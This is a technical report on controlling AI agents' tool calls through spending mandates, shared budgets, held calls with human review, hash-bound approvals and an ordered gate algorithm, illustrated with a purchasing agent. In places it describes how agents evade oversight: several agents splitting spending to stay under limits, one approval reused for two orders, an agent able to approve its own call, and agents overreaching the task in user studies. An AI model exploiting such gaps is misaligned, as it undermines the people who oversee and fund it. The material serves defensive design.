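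#### Uses are not money

Assay's store has columns for the number of uses and the limit on them, but none for money. The most an agent can spend under a mandate is therefore

number of uses × maximum value per use,

and even this holds only if the gate compares each price with the maximum, which the draft leaves out. If the purchasing agent may place four orders of up to $500, it could spend $2,000, more than twice the $900 the office manager intended. To guarantee $900 by counting uses alone, she would have to allow a single order. By default, the number of uses has no limit, so neither does the total.

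The remedy is to add the budget's cap, settled amount and reserved amount to the same store, then reserve the money and count the use in one transaction. If either would exceed its limit, the gate changes nothing.

#### The nonce problem

Step 3 also limits a mandate that contains a nonce to one order, even if the mandate allows more. Suppose a transaction mandate allows ten uses and contains a nonce. The first order stores the nonce. The second order has a new identifier, so the gate goes on to step 3, finds the nonce already stored and refuses the order.

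The *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* recommends a nonce for transaction mandates but does not require one, so a multi-use mandate can work if it omits the nonce. The purchasing agent's mandate would have to omit it, and would then lose its link to one session. The draft's example avoids this problem because it allows only one use.

A small change would let multi-use mandates keep their nonces. The store already records which mandate each nonce came with, so the gate could accept a repeated nonce from the same mandate and refuse one that arrives with a different mandate. The use counter would limit how many times each mandate can be used.

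### Small calls that add up

A gate that checks each call separately can't enforce a limit on the total across calls. In an example from *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), a policy lets an agent make purchases of up to $100 without approval and spend at most $250 a day. Three purchases of $90 would each pass the first limit but together break the second.

The same problem affects thresholds for review. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) describes five transfers of $4,800 to one recipient within half an hour. Each is below the $5,000 at which a second person must approve, but they total $24,000. If the gate applied the threshold to the running total for each recipient, it would pass the first transfer but hold the second, which would bring the total to $9,600.

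Tracking each agent's total spending separately may not be enough. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, notes that several agents can divide the spending among themselves while each stays within its own rules. The gate should therefore track the agents' combined spending for whoever the limit protects, which is usually the firm.

Agents can collectively exceed a firm's limit without coordinating. Mohammadi simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, at a firm prepared to risk $250,000 a day. A supplier's price alert made buying attractive to all of them at once. Checks on individual orders approved every purchase, yet the firm exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. The individual limits were enough with ten agents, but with a thousand the firm reached 48 times its limit. A shared budget kept the firm within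 the limit in all 300 runs, provided that the gate estimated the risk of each order correctly.

Mohammadi also looked for this pattern in records of 38,452 agent runs from two public benchmarks. Which outside action an agent took depended mostly on the task, not on the agent. Agents that share a trigger are therefore likely to spend at the same time.

Some published schemes declare a total that they can't enforce. The sample passport in Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport lists a limit of $5,000 per transaction and a cap of $25,000 a day. But the rules may only compare details of the current call with limits in the passport, so the gate can't check how much the agent has already spent that day. The passport's limit of 60 calls a minute has the same problem, because enforcing it requires a running count.

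Uchibeke acknowledges that small transfers could together exceed a total. He reports that the draft of version 1.1 adds rules that keep a running total for each agent over a sliding window. Two agents would still need a shared total, because these totals are separate. The five $4,800 transfers would still pass, since their sum of $24,000 is below the daily cap.

Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements for authorising agents from a review of 89 sources. They say the main requirement that existing mechanisms don't meet is aggregation bounds, their term for limits on what permitted calls can add up to. They conclude that the other large gap is enforcing decisions at run time. The finding is a judgement based on published designs, and private systems may do better. For example, banks have long kept running totals for payment cards.

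### Sharing a budget with sub-agents

An agent can share its budget by giving each sub-agent a separate allowance or by letting them all draw on one pool. SatGate's vendor guide *MCP Budget Enforcement* (2026) illustrates separate allowances with a coordinator that starts with 500 credits, gives 100 to a research agent and 200 to a coding agent, and keeps 200. The combined budget stays at 500 because the coordinator can no longer spend what it gave away.

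This works only if the subtraction is correct. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative allowances. A parent with $500 could assign −$200 to a sub-agent and end up with $700. The next version fixed this by requiring every amount to be finite and non-negative. It also prevents a sub-agent from having an unlimited allowance for anything its parent has a limit on.

Separate allowances can leave money idle. If the sub-agent that orders chairs gets $350 and spends $320, the parent cannot spend the other $30 until the gate returns it. The gate should return it only after the sub-agent has stopped and its last reservation has settled.

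With a shared pool, no money goes unused while another sub-agent needs it, but one sub-agent can use up everything. Mohammadi combines the two approaches by checking each reservation against the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the whole firm in one indivisible step. In his simulation, one faulty workflow left another with only 48% of its usual throughput. Capping each workflow at 60% of the firm's budget raised that figure to 89%. The caps could add up to more than 100% because the firm's limit still applied.

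### Time windows and circuit breakers

A daily cap that resets at midnight allows bursts around the reset. An agent could spend $900 at 23:50 and another $900 at 00:10. A rolling window prevents this by counting all spending from the past 24 hours, so the second $900 would have to wait until 23:50 the next day. The gate then needs to store the time and amount of each purchase instead of a single total.

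An agent can still overspend by spreading purchases over time. In Mohammadi's simulation, the budget reset in each of three windows, which let through 72% of a deliberately paced series of purchases. An operator can add a limit over a longer window, such as $5,000 a month on top of $900 a day, and require every order to fit both.

Some runaway behaviour never reaches a spending limit. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that keeps restarting a program when the real problem is a failing database. The restarts cost nothing and make the incident worse. His framework limits the number of changes to each object and adds a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and passes the incident to a person after repeated failed repairs, repeated refusals or a change that doesn't improve the original problem.

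A circuit breaker can't replace reservations, because it reacts to what has already happened. Mohammadi tested one that stopped all agents when their losses reached the firm's limit. With instant information, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit. When the information arrived 50 time steps late, as long as the burst of buying lasted, losses reached 2.2 times the limit.

### When the budget runs out

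The gate can refuse further calls or ask a person for more money. *Concordat* stops the run as soon as any limited amount reaches zero. SatGate returns an error with the price and the remaining balance, so the agent can look for something cheaper. The error should also distinguish spent money from reserved money, because the agent may only need to wait. After the race above, the agent has $320 available, but it could have $720 again if the first supplier rejects the order.

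Refusing calls can also block legitimate work. In Mohammadi's simulation, a burst of buying used up the budget, and ordinary orders failed until the next window. Allowing an approver to admit up to 50 extra orders per window restored 93% of the ordinary business and added $75,000 of risk. His design charges these orders to a separate exception budget, so the original cap stays the same and an auditor can see how much of the excess someone approved.

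Who can approve more budget depends on who set the limit. The office manager set the purchasing agent's $900 limit, so the gate should refuse an order above it, as it would one from an unlisted supplier, unless she signs a new mandate. The operator usually sets the limit on model tokens, and its staff can extend it. In either case, whoever decides should see what the agent has used its budget for, because an agent stuck in a loop will also use up its budget and ask for more.

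### Why a budget does not measure harm

A call's price is a poor guide to the harm it could do. A $400 order for refundable chairs uses almost half of the purchasing agent's daily budget, while making a customer database public would use none.

Mohammadi proposes a second kind of budget that counts only the loss that would remain from each call after refunds and repairs. If the supplier keeps 15% of the price of returned chairs, a $320 chair order would use $48 of this budget, while a made-to-measure desk at the same price would use all $320. In his simulation, measuring orders this way let the agents do 1.8 times as much business as a cap on face value, at the same limit on risk.

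The results depend heavily on how much the gate charges. When it charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs, though the accounts showed no problem. When it charged four times too much, only 5% of the proposed business went through. Overcharging is the safer mistake because, like denying by default, it blocks legitimate business rather than allowing excess losses.

Prices that are right on an ordinary day can be too low when many orders go wrong together. In Mohammadi's simulation, the firm normally recovered 75% of an order's value, and the gate charged 52% of the value, enough to cover the loss on 95% of orders. When the event that triggered the buying also cut recovery to 25%, the average loss rose to 75% of the value. Losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the accounts still showed the firm within it. Raising the charges during the burst helped only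 if the gate detected the change almost at once. Mohammadi considers this the main unsolved problem in his design. His simulation also started from known prices, which a real firm wouldn't have.

Mohammadi suggests separate budgets for harms that have no agreed price, such as lost data and downtime. A firm might accept ten minutes of downtime a month, and the gate could count downtime against that limit. If the firm can't accept any leaked customer records, it needs a rule that refuses the call, which has the same effect as a budget of zero but requires less accounting.

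## How a held call is reviewed

At 10:00 the purchasing agent tries to order the $320 made-to-measure desk. The order is within the agent's mandate and budget, but an agent in the middle tier can't buy non-refundable goods without review, so the gate holds the call. The supplier has received nothing yet. The office manager must decide whether the order should go ahead, and the gate must send exactly what she approved.

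### From suspension to release

In Metere's design, every irreversible call passes through four states. The runtime, the software that runs the agent, links the records with a shared request identifier.

| State | What happens | The desk order |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The runtime logs the call, its arguments and the agent's reasoning | `place_order`, one desk, $320, at 10:00 |
| Decide | A component called the broker approves or denies the call, and the runtime logs the answer and the broker's identity | The office manager approves at 10:25 |
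| Execute | If the broker approved, the runtime makes the call and logs success or an error | The supplier accepts the order at 10:26 |
| Audit | The linked records form a complete trace | An auditor can follow the order from request to result |

The broker can ask a person, deny every call, apply a policy file that the model can't reach, or pass the request to a remote service. If it asks a person and nobody answers in time, it denies the call. The broker has only two possible answers, so the log could show the same "deny" for a call that someone rejected and a call that nobody looked at. An operator should record which of these happened, because a timeout isn't evidence about whether the call was a good idea.

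AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* explains how to pause the work. The workflow issues a token and stops. A separate approval application receives the token, shows the request to a reviewer, and returns the token with the answer. Before notifying anyone, the system saves the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences in durable storage. The notification can then be short, and the reviewer signs in to read the rest.

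A held call should go to whoever has authority over what it would change. The office manager can decide about the desk because she issued the mandate. In Vuppala's example of the usage dashboard, the request should go to the dashboard's owner, not to Emily, who wants access.

If the first reviewer is away, AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or to management, and normally blocking the call if the time limit runs out. Treating silence as approval would let the most calls through unreviewed when reviewers were busiest. But blocking can also do harm when a call is urgent. Buying a desk can wait until tomorrow, while a restart during an outage may be useless after ten minutes, so the time limit and the number of backup reviewers should depend on how urgent the call is.

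A reviewer who rejects a call should be able to say whether they are denying that one action or ruling out the entire approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools make this distinction. If the office manager rejects the desk without explanation, the agent may propose a similar desk from another workshop.

### What the reviewer sees

In Podala Narasimha's gate, the reviewer sees who made the request, the agent's reason, the exact arguments and a dry-run diff, which lists what the call would change. For the desk, a useful preview would include the total price with delivery, the address and the workshop's no-returns policy. The gate should take these details from the call and the supplier's system. The reason can only come from the agent, so the screen should label it as the agent's.

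Seeing the exact call may still not be enough for a reviewer to judge it. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the earlier copying step put data in the file that the auditor was not supposed to receive.

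The researchers designed a prompt that shows the reviewer the user's original restriction and the exact call. It also states in plain words that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the call would send it to the auditor, with links to the logged events that support this. The prompt doesn't label the call a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the combined effect with the restriction. The facts in the prompt come from a monitor that tracks which files the agent made from which data and doesn't use the agent's own account. In a separate test, the monitor missed about 13 of 120 violations, and a reviewer would have had no warning about those.

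Most products show much less. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, the typical production prompt is a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script.

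### Binding the approval to one call

The office manager's approval must release only the order they reviewed. Podala Narasimha ties each approval to a hash of the tool name and arguments, so that it can't be used for a different call, and gives it an expiry time. A gate could do this as follows.

1. Write the held call in canonical form and hash it.
2. Show the reviewer that same call.
3. Store the approval with the hash, the request identifier, the reviewer's identity and an expiry time.
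4. Just before release, hash the call again and compare the two hashes.
5. Mark the approval as used.

This works like the order hash in a transaction mandate. If the agent changes the quantity from one desk to ten after approval, the hashes differ and the larger order needs its own review.

Step 5 is necessary because two identical orders have the same hash. Without it, the agent could use one approval to buy two desks before the approval expired.

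The hash also covers only the call's arguments. If the call is "send `report.csv` to the auditor", the file could change after approval without changing the hash. For calls that refer to a file, the gate should also hash the file's contents, or make a copy for the reviewer and send that copy.

The expiry time matters because the facts behind an approval, like those behind a mandate, can change while it is still in force. For example, the workshop might raise its price at noon. The gate also has to repeat its other checks after the approval, since the mandate may have ended while the call was waiting.

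### Keeping approval out of the agent's reach

Approving the desk order needs a credential and a channel that the agent can't use. If the agent could approve the order itself, whatever led it to make a bad call, such as a misunderstanding or a misleading document, could also lead it to approve that call. In AWS's design, for example, the agent must have no access to the approval application's credentials, because it could use them to restart the workflow.

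Out-of-band approval moves the decision to a separate device. Under one standard for this, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the program that needs approval sends a request to an identity provider, the service that handles logins. The provider contacts the person on a registered device and later gives the program the result.

IBM, the identity company Auth0 and Yubico, a maker of hardware security keys, have announced a design that combines CIBA with a physical key:

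1. An IBM agent proposes an action, and a policy engine decides whether it needs approval. Routine actions go ahead.
2. For a high-risk action, Auth0 uses CIBA to send the details to the responsible person, such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X".
3. The person approves or rejects the request. For the highest-risk actions, approval requires tapping a YubiKey, which contains a private key.

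*Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, a TechRadar article by a Yubico product manager, argues for the last step. The security key produces a signature bound to one approval request, while criminals can intercept text-message codes and phone notifications more easily. The product manager is promoting his employer's product, and neither he nor IBM reports how often the design prevents a wrong approval. The underlying argument is still sound, because software that has taken over the agent's computer can't press a physical button.

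A tap proves only that someone touched the key, so the operator can also require a PIN or fingerprint to establish who it was. A typical YubiKey has no screen, so the person reads the request on a phone or computer and has to trust that the key is signing the same request. If the screen shows an order for one desk but the key signs an order for ten, the signature will be valid for ten.

### Proof of approval and evidence of understanding

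IBM describes the benefit of a signed approval as non-repudiation, which means the person can't later deny having approved the action. This helps establish responsibility after a mistake but doesn't make the mistake much less likely, because a signature is just as valid after a one-second glance as after ten minutes of reading.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent operates at a higher level of autonomy than its settings indicate. It suggests checking for this by measuring how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their decisions. It also suggests planting proposals known to be wrong and blocking them before they take effect.

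Planted errors are the most direct evidence, because the operator knows the right answer. They also let the operator estimate *q*, the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong call, which is needed for the earlier comparison of costs. The estimate is imprecise unless the operator plants many errors. If a reviewer catches 18 of 30, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 75%. Response times are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A reviewer who approves a $320 desk in four seconds may be careless, or may have been expecting the order.

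### How often reviewers catch bad calls

Anthropic once reported that users approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, so they don't agree to everything automatically.

An approval rate doesn't measure how many mistakes users make, though. If 3% of calls were bad and users rejected exactly those, they would approve 97% and make no errors. They would also approve 97% if they rejected 3% of calls at random. To count the mistakes, researchers need to know which calls were bad, as they did in three experiments in 2026.

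| Experiment | Reviewers | What they reviewed | Bad calls approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command among ordinary prompts | 86.4% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 12 requests, half of them unsafe | 55.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task | 40.3% |

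In Anthropic's experiment, testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used this result to justify replacing manual prompts with its own classifier. The testers also weren't risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. The drop from 17% to 5% could partly reflect a change in who was responding, since people who click quickly see more prompts and so make up more of the later responses. But such effects would have to be very large for 13.6% to be reassuring.

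Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Those who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. Not all of these approvals were clear mistakes, since 30 of these 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. The remaining approvals include those of 12 participants who let the agent read private messages.

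People approved the most bad calls in the experiment where such calls were rarest. This may be because reviewers stop looking for problems they rarely see, but the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and definition of a bad call. If rarity is the cause, reviewers at work may do worse than the volunteers, because half the requests the volunteers reviewed were unsafe.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people over a longer period, through 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had proposed to software projects. As reviewers gained experience with agents' work, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. The agents' changes stayed about the same size, so easier work is not an obvious explanation. But the agents'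 code might have improved, in which case some of the extra approvals were deserved.

There is also evidence that supervision helps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. They often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as failing to read the full terms. But they paid less attention to the rest of the page, and some missed actions while switching between the agent's plan and its screen.

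These participants watched the agent work instead of answering one prompt after another. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to be moving toward the same approach. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which they turned on automatic approval more often than new users but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works for an agent that is editing code on a laptop, but for the desk an interruption would come too late, because the workshop would already have the order.

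### Approval fatigue and its remedies

One objection to holding calls is that frequent prompts train people to approve without reading. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a reviewer who sees five requests and reads each one, and another who has just approved the three-hundredth routine action and is likely to approve a malicious one from habit. The paper's results come from a model of fatigue, not experiments on people, but the decline in Anthropic's study is consistent with that model.

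Tired users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. A gate for consequential calls shouldn't give users this option, but these figures suggest that operators will face considerable pressure to add it.

#### Fewer prompts

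A sandbox restricts the files and network addresses an agent can reach, which makes many permission prompts unnecessary. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in internal use. Relying on a sandbox is safe only if its boundaries are right. A standing approval can also remove repeated questions. AWS recommends tying it to a specific command, set of arguments or resource. For higher-risk calls, AWS recommends either requiring reviewers to renew the approval regularly or not allowing standing approvals at all. The office manager might approve desks from one workshop at up to $350 each for a month, but approving all future orders would effectively remove the review.

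People don't necessarily review more carefully when they get fewer prompts. One group in Yan's study set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but after statistical adjustment, this group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every action.

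Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw. Setting the rules themselves may have made them trust whatever came through. The study can't establish that, partly because Yan assigned some later participants to this group without randomising them. An operator should therefore measure whether reviewers catch more overreaching actions when they see fewer prompts, rather than assume they do.

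#### Better previews

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* compared four displays, with 20 people using each.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
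| The same facts organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Reorganising the same facts seems to have helped a little more, with an adjusted reduction in unsafe approvals of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the reorganised display.

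If a reviewer achieved the rates in the bottom row for the $5,000 call in the earlier cost comparison, review would prevent about $18.95 of expected losses and cost about $13.05. The net benefit would be about $5.90 per call, compared with about $1.10 with the short description. The longer reading time would reduce the gain slightly.

A clearer display doesn't always help reviewers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) redesigned the record of an agent's steps to make errors easier to find, but measured no meaningful effect on reviewers' overall accuracy. Operators should test a new preview with planted errors before relying on it.

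#### A second reviewer

If each reviewer catches 45% of wrong calls and their errors are independent, two reviewers miss about 30% (0.55 × 0.55) and catch about 70%. The chance of rejecting a good call also rises, from 8% to about 15%, because either reviewer can reject it.

In practice, the two reviewers' errors probably won't be independent. Two people who read the same uninformative prompt about `setup.py` will tend to make the same mistake, and each may assume the other is checking carefully. The second reviewer would add more by checking something different. For example, the office manager could judge whether the firm needs the desk, while someone in accounts checks the supplier and the payment terms.

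#### Automated pre-screening

Software can decide some of the calls that would otherwise go to a person. In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it would have allowed. Its performance stayed the same through long sessions.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar feature in Codex, the company's coding agent. When Codex requests an action outside its sandbox, a separate reviewer agent decides whether to allow it and gives a reason. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". If the reviewer refuses, Codex has to find a safer way or ask the user. Repeated refusals stop the task, so Codex can't keep trying until the reviewer approves.

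To assess whether Auto-review was convenient enough, OpenAI compared its acceptance rate with requests that users had approved. It tested safety separately, on data that included artificial dangerous cases. Agreement with users alone would be a poor measure of safety, because users approve too much. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* describes a model that predicted people's data-sharing choices with about 85% accuracy. In the same study, about 90% of participants shared data that the task didn't need in at least some scenarios, so a model that predicted their choices perfectly would share that data too.

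AWS warns that a model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent could wrongly classify a request as low-risk. It recommends using fixed rules to make the final decision about risk, with a model's assessment only as an optional input. Similarly, in the arrangement described earlier, a learned router can't overturn a fixed rule that holds a call.

### How many calls one reviewer can handle

Even an attentive reviewer has only so many hours. Suppose one person handles 20 held calls an hour, or one every three minutes on average. In the simplest queueing model, known as M/M/1, calls arrive at random, review times vary at random around their average, and the reviewer takes the calls in order. If *μ* is the number of calls the reviewer can handle in an hour and *λ* the number that arrive, the average time from a call's arrival to its decision is

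1/(*μ* − *λ*) hours.

The chance that a call takes longer than *T* hours is *e*<sup>−(*μ* − *λ*)*T*</sup>. The last column uses this formula for a time limit of one hour.

| Arrivals per hour | Time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number of calls waiting or under review | Calls still undecided after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 1 | Under 0.01% |
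| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 9 | 14% |
| 19.5 | 97.5% | 2 hours | 39 | 61% |

Raising arrivals from 18 to 19.5 an hour adds only 8% more work but quadruples the average delay. The reviewer can't save idle minutes from a quiet spell for when several calls arrive together. With hardly any idle time, a backlog takes very long to clear.

If held calls expire after an hour and count as refused, many good calls in the busier rows will fail because nobody reviewed them in time. The true shares would be somewhat lower, because expired calls leave the queue and shorten it for the others. The figures are also long-run averages, and a reviewer who started each morning with an empty queue wouldn't reach an average delay of two hours within one working day. But real calls tend to arrive in bursts, which make delays longer. In Mohammadi's simulation, for example, purchasing agents all reacted to the same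 price alert.

Small changes can help a lot when the reviewer is near full capacity. If pre-screening removes a fifth of the 19.5 calls an hour, 15.6 remain and the average time falls from two hours to about 14 minutes. A second person sharing the queue would cut it to about four minutes. But if both people must approve every call, each still has 19.5 calls an hour to review and the long delays remain.

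The same arithmetic shows why a backlog encourages careless review. At 18 calls an hour, spending ten more seconds on each review raises the average time to a decision from 30 minutes to 63, while speeding up to 30 reviews an hour cuts it to five. Everyone waiting for a decision will welcome the shorter delay, and hardly anyone will notice that the reviewer has stopped reading the arguments. An operator should therefore track both the queue length and whether reviewers catch planted errors, and hold fewer calls or add reviewers before the queue gets long.

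### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people in charge of oversight must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
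- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output; and
- stop the system safely.

The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. It comes closest to this for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

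"High-risk" in the Act describes a system and its use, not a single call. The term covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to education. The purchasing agent wouldn't normally fall under Article 14, even though the gate holds its order for human review. An agent that ranks job applicants generally would, even if it only made read calls that a gate would let through. A firm therefore can't use its list of held calls to tell which of its systems the Act covers.

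These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

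## Putting the checks in order: one gate from request to record

A gate with sound checks can still produce the wrong result if it runs them in the wrong order. If it requests approval before checking the budget, the office manager may approve an order that the agent can't pay for. If it verifies the mandate only once, it may send an order after she has withdrawn the authority for it.

### The combined algorithm

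The algorithm below combines published designs and does not describe any one product. DENY means the gate releases any reservation, records the reason and returns a refusal to the agent.

```
For each tool call:

 1. Give the call an identifier, write it in canonical form and hash it.
 2. Identify the agent from its credential.
      Unknown agent -> DENY
 3. Verify the mandate and compare it with the call.
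      Mandate not current, or call outside it -> DENY
 4. Look up the agent's trust tier in the registry.
 5. Classify the call by its tool, arguments and environment.
 6. Apply the rule for this tier and class: RUN, REVIEW or FORBID.
      FORBID -> DENY
 7. In one transaction, reserve the highest possible cost
    and one use of the mandate.
      Not enough of either -> DENY
 8. If the rule is REVIEW, save the call and ask a reviewer.
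      Rejection, or no answer in time -> DENY
      Approval -> continue
 9. In one transaction, repeat the time-sensitive checks,
    record the decision and mark the call as sent.
      Any part fails -> DENY
10. Send the call to the tool, with its identifier.
11. Outcome known -> settle the actual cost and release the rest.
    No reply -> keep the reservation until the outcome is known.
12. Record the outcome and return the result to the agent.

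Up to step 9, a check that the gate cannot complete counts as failed.
```

The time-sensitive checks in step 9 cover anything that may have changed since the gate's last check. The mandate must still be current, and the agent's tier must still permit the call. If a person reviewed the call, the approval must be unexpired, unused and for exactly this call. The gate doesn't need to verify the mandate's signature again, because that result can't change.

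Unreviewed calls also go through step 9. The repeated checks add little work, and every call leaves the gate by the same exit.

Marking the call as sent in the same transaction as the revocation check establishes whether the revocation or the call came first. If the revocation came first, the gate refuses the call. If it came later, the order is already on its way, and the firm has to cancel it with the supplier. This only works if the gate keeps revocations and calls in the same database. If the gate crashes just after step 9, the database will show the call as sent even though it may never have gone out, so the gate should treat the call's outcome as unknown.

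An agent can continue other work while a call is held for approval. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the software saves the complete call and gives the agent an identifier for the pending approval and an estimated wait. After approval, the software resumes from the saved copy at the exact point where it stopped, so the arguments can't change. But the mandate behind the call may have lapsed during the wait, so the combined algorithm goes on to step 9 instead of straight to the tool.

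### The purchasing agent's day

The purchasing agent starts the day with $900. Its mandate runs until 18:00, and its tier requires review for non-refundable goods.

| Time | Event | What the gate does | Settled | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:30 | The agent searches the catalogue | Allows the search, which costs nothing | $0 | $0 | $900 |
| 09:40 | It orders a refundable chair for $180 | Reserves $180, sends the order and settles it | $180 | $0 | $720 |
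| 10:15 | It orders a $150 lamp from an unlisted supplier | Refuses the order at step 3, because the mandate doesn't cover it | $180 | $0 | $720 |
| 13:30 | It orders a made-to-measure cabinet for $480, non-refundable | Reserves $480 and holds the call | $180 | $480 | $240 |
| 13:50 | The office manager approves the cabinet | Waits, because the workshop's ordering system is down | $180 | $480 | $240 |
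| 14:00 | She learns that the office is moving and revokes the mandate | Stores the revocation | $180 | $480 | $240 |
| 14:05 | The workshop's system comes back | Repeats the checks, finds the revocation, refuses the order and releases $480 | $180 | $0 | $720 |

At 14:05 the cabinet is still within the price limit, the budget still covers it and the approval is genuine. A gate that sent approved orders to the workshop without further checks would have let the purchase through. The budget has $720 left at the end, but the agent can't spend it without a new mandate.

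Now suppose that the office isn't moving and nobody revokes the mandate, but the office manager doesn't like the cabinet.

| Time | Event | What the gate does | Settled | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | The office manager rejects the cabinet | Releases $480 | $180 | $0 | $720 |
| 14:10 | Two refundable $400 orders arrive together | Reserves $400 for one and refuses the other, because only $320 remains | $180 | $400 | $320 |
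| 14:11 | The supplier accepts the first order and charges $400 | Settles $400 | $580 | $0 | $320 |

If the office manager had taken until 14:15 to reject the cabinet, only $240 would have been available at 14:10, and the gate would have refused both orders.

### What different orders gain

If a call has to pass every check, and the checks only read information, their order affects only how fast the gate responds and which reason the agent gets for a refusal, not whether the call passes. Order matters more for steps that change something, such as reserving money or counting a use, and for steps that take up a person's time.

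The designs below differ mainly in where they put those steps. Microsoft's guide for MCP servers describes two of them, a "trust proxy" that checks the agent and a gateway that checks the call. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) is a draft specification for the gateway. FluidZero's *The permission gate* documents software that runs agents in sandboxes. The other two designs are OAP and Assay.

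| Design | Order of the checks | What the order gains |
|---|---|---|
| OAP | Passport active, capability listed, policy found, assurance level, rules, approval | Nobody reviews a call that a rule already forbids |
| Assay | Deny and allow lists and rate limits, mandate, use count, then run and record | A call with an invalid mandate doesn't use the mandate up |
| Microsoft's trust proxy | Identity given, agent not blocked, tool not blocked, trust score, capabilities, rate limit | A refused call doesn't count towards the rate limit |
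| Microsoft's guide, gateway | Deny list, allow list, arguments, call budget, approval | Nobody reviews a call that is over budget |
| Microsoft's draft specification, gateway | Deny list, allow list, approval, call budget | A rejected call uses no budget |
| FluidZero | Budget, tools, arguments, trust tier, policy, approval | A run that has used up its allowance stops at once |

The trust proxy's six checks don't examine the call's arguments, so the proxy can't distinguish a $40 order from a $4,000 one. It is useful as a first filter before the gateway.

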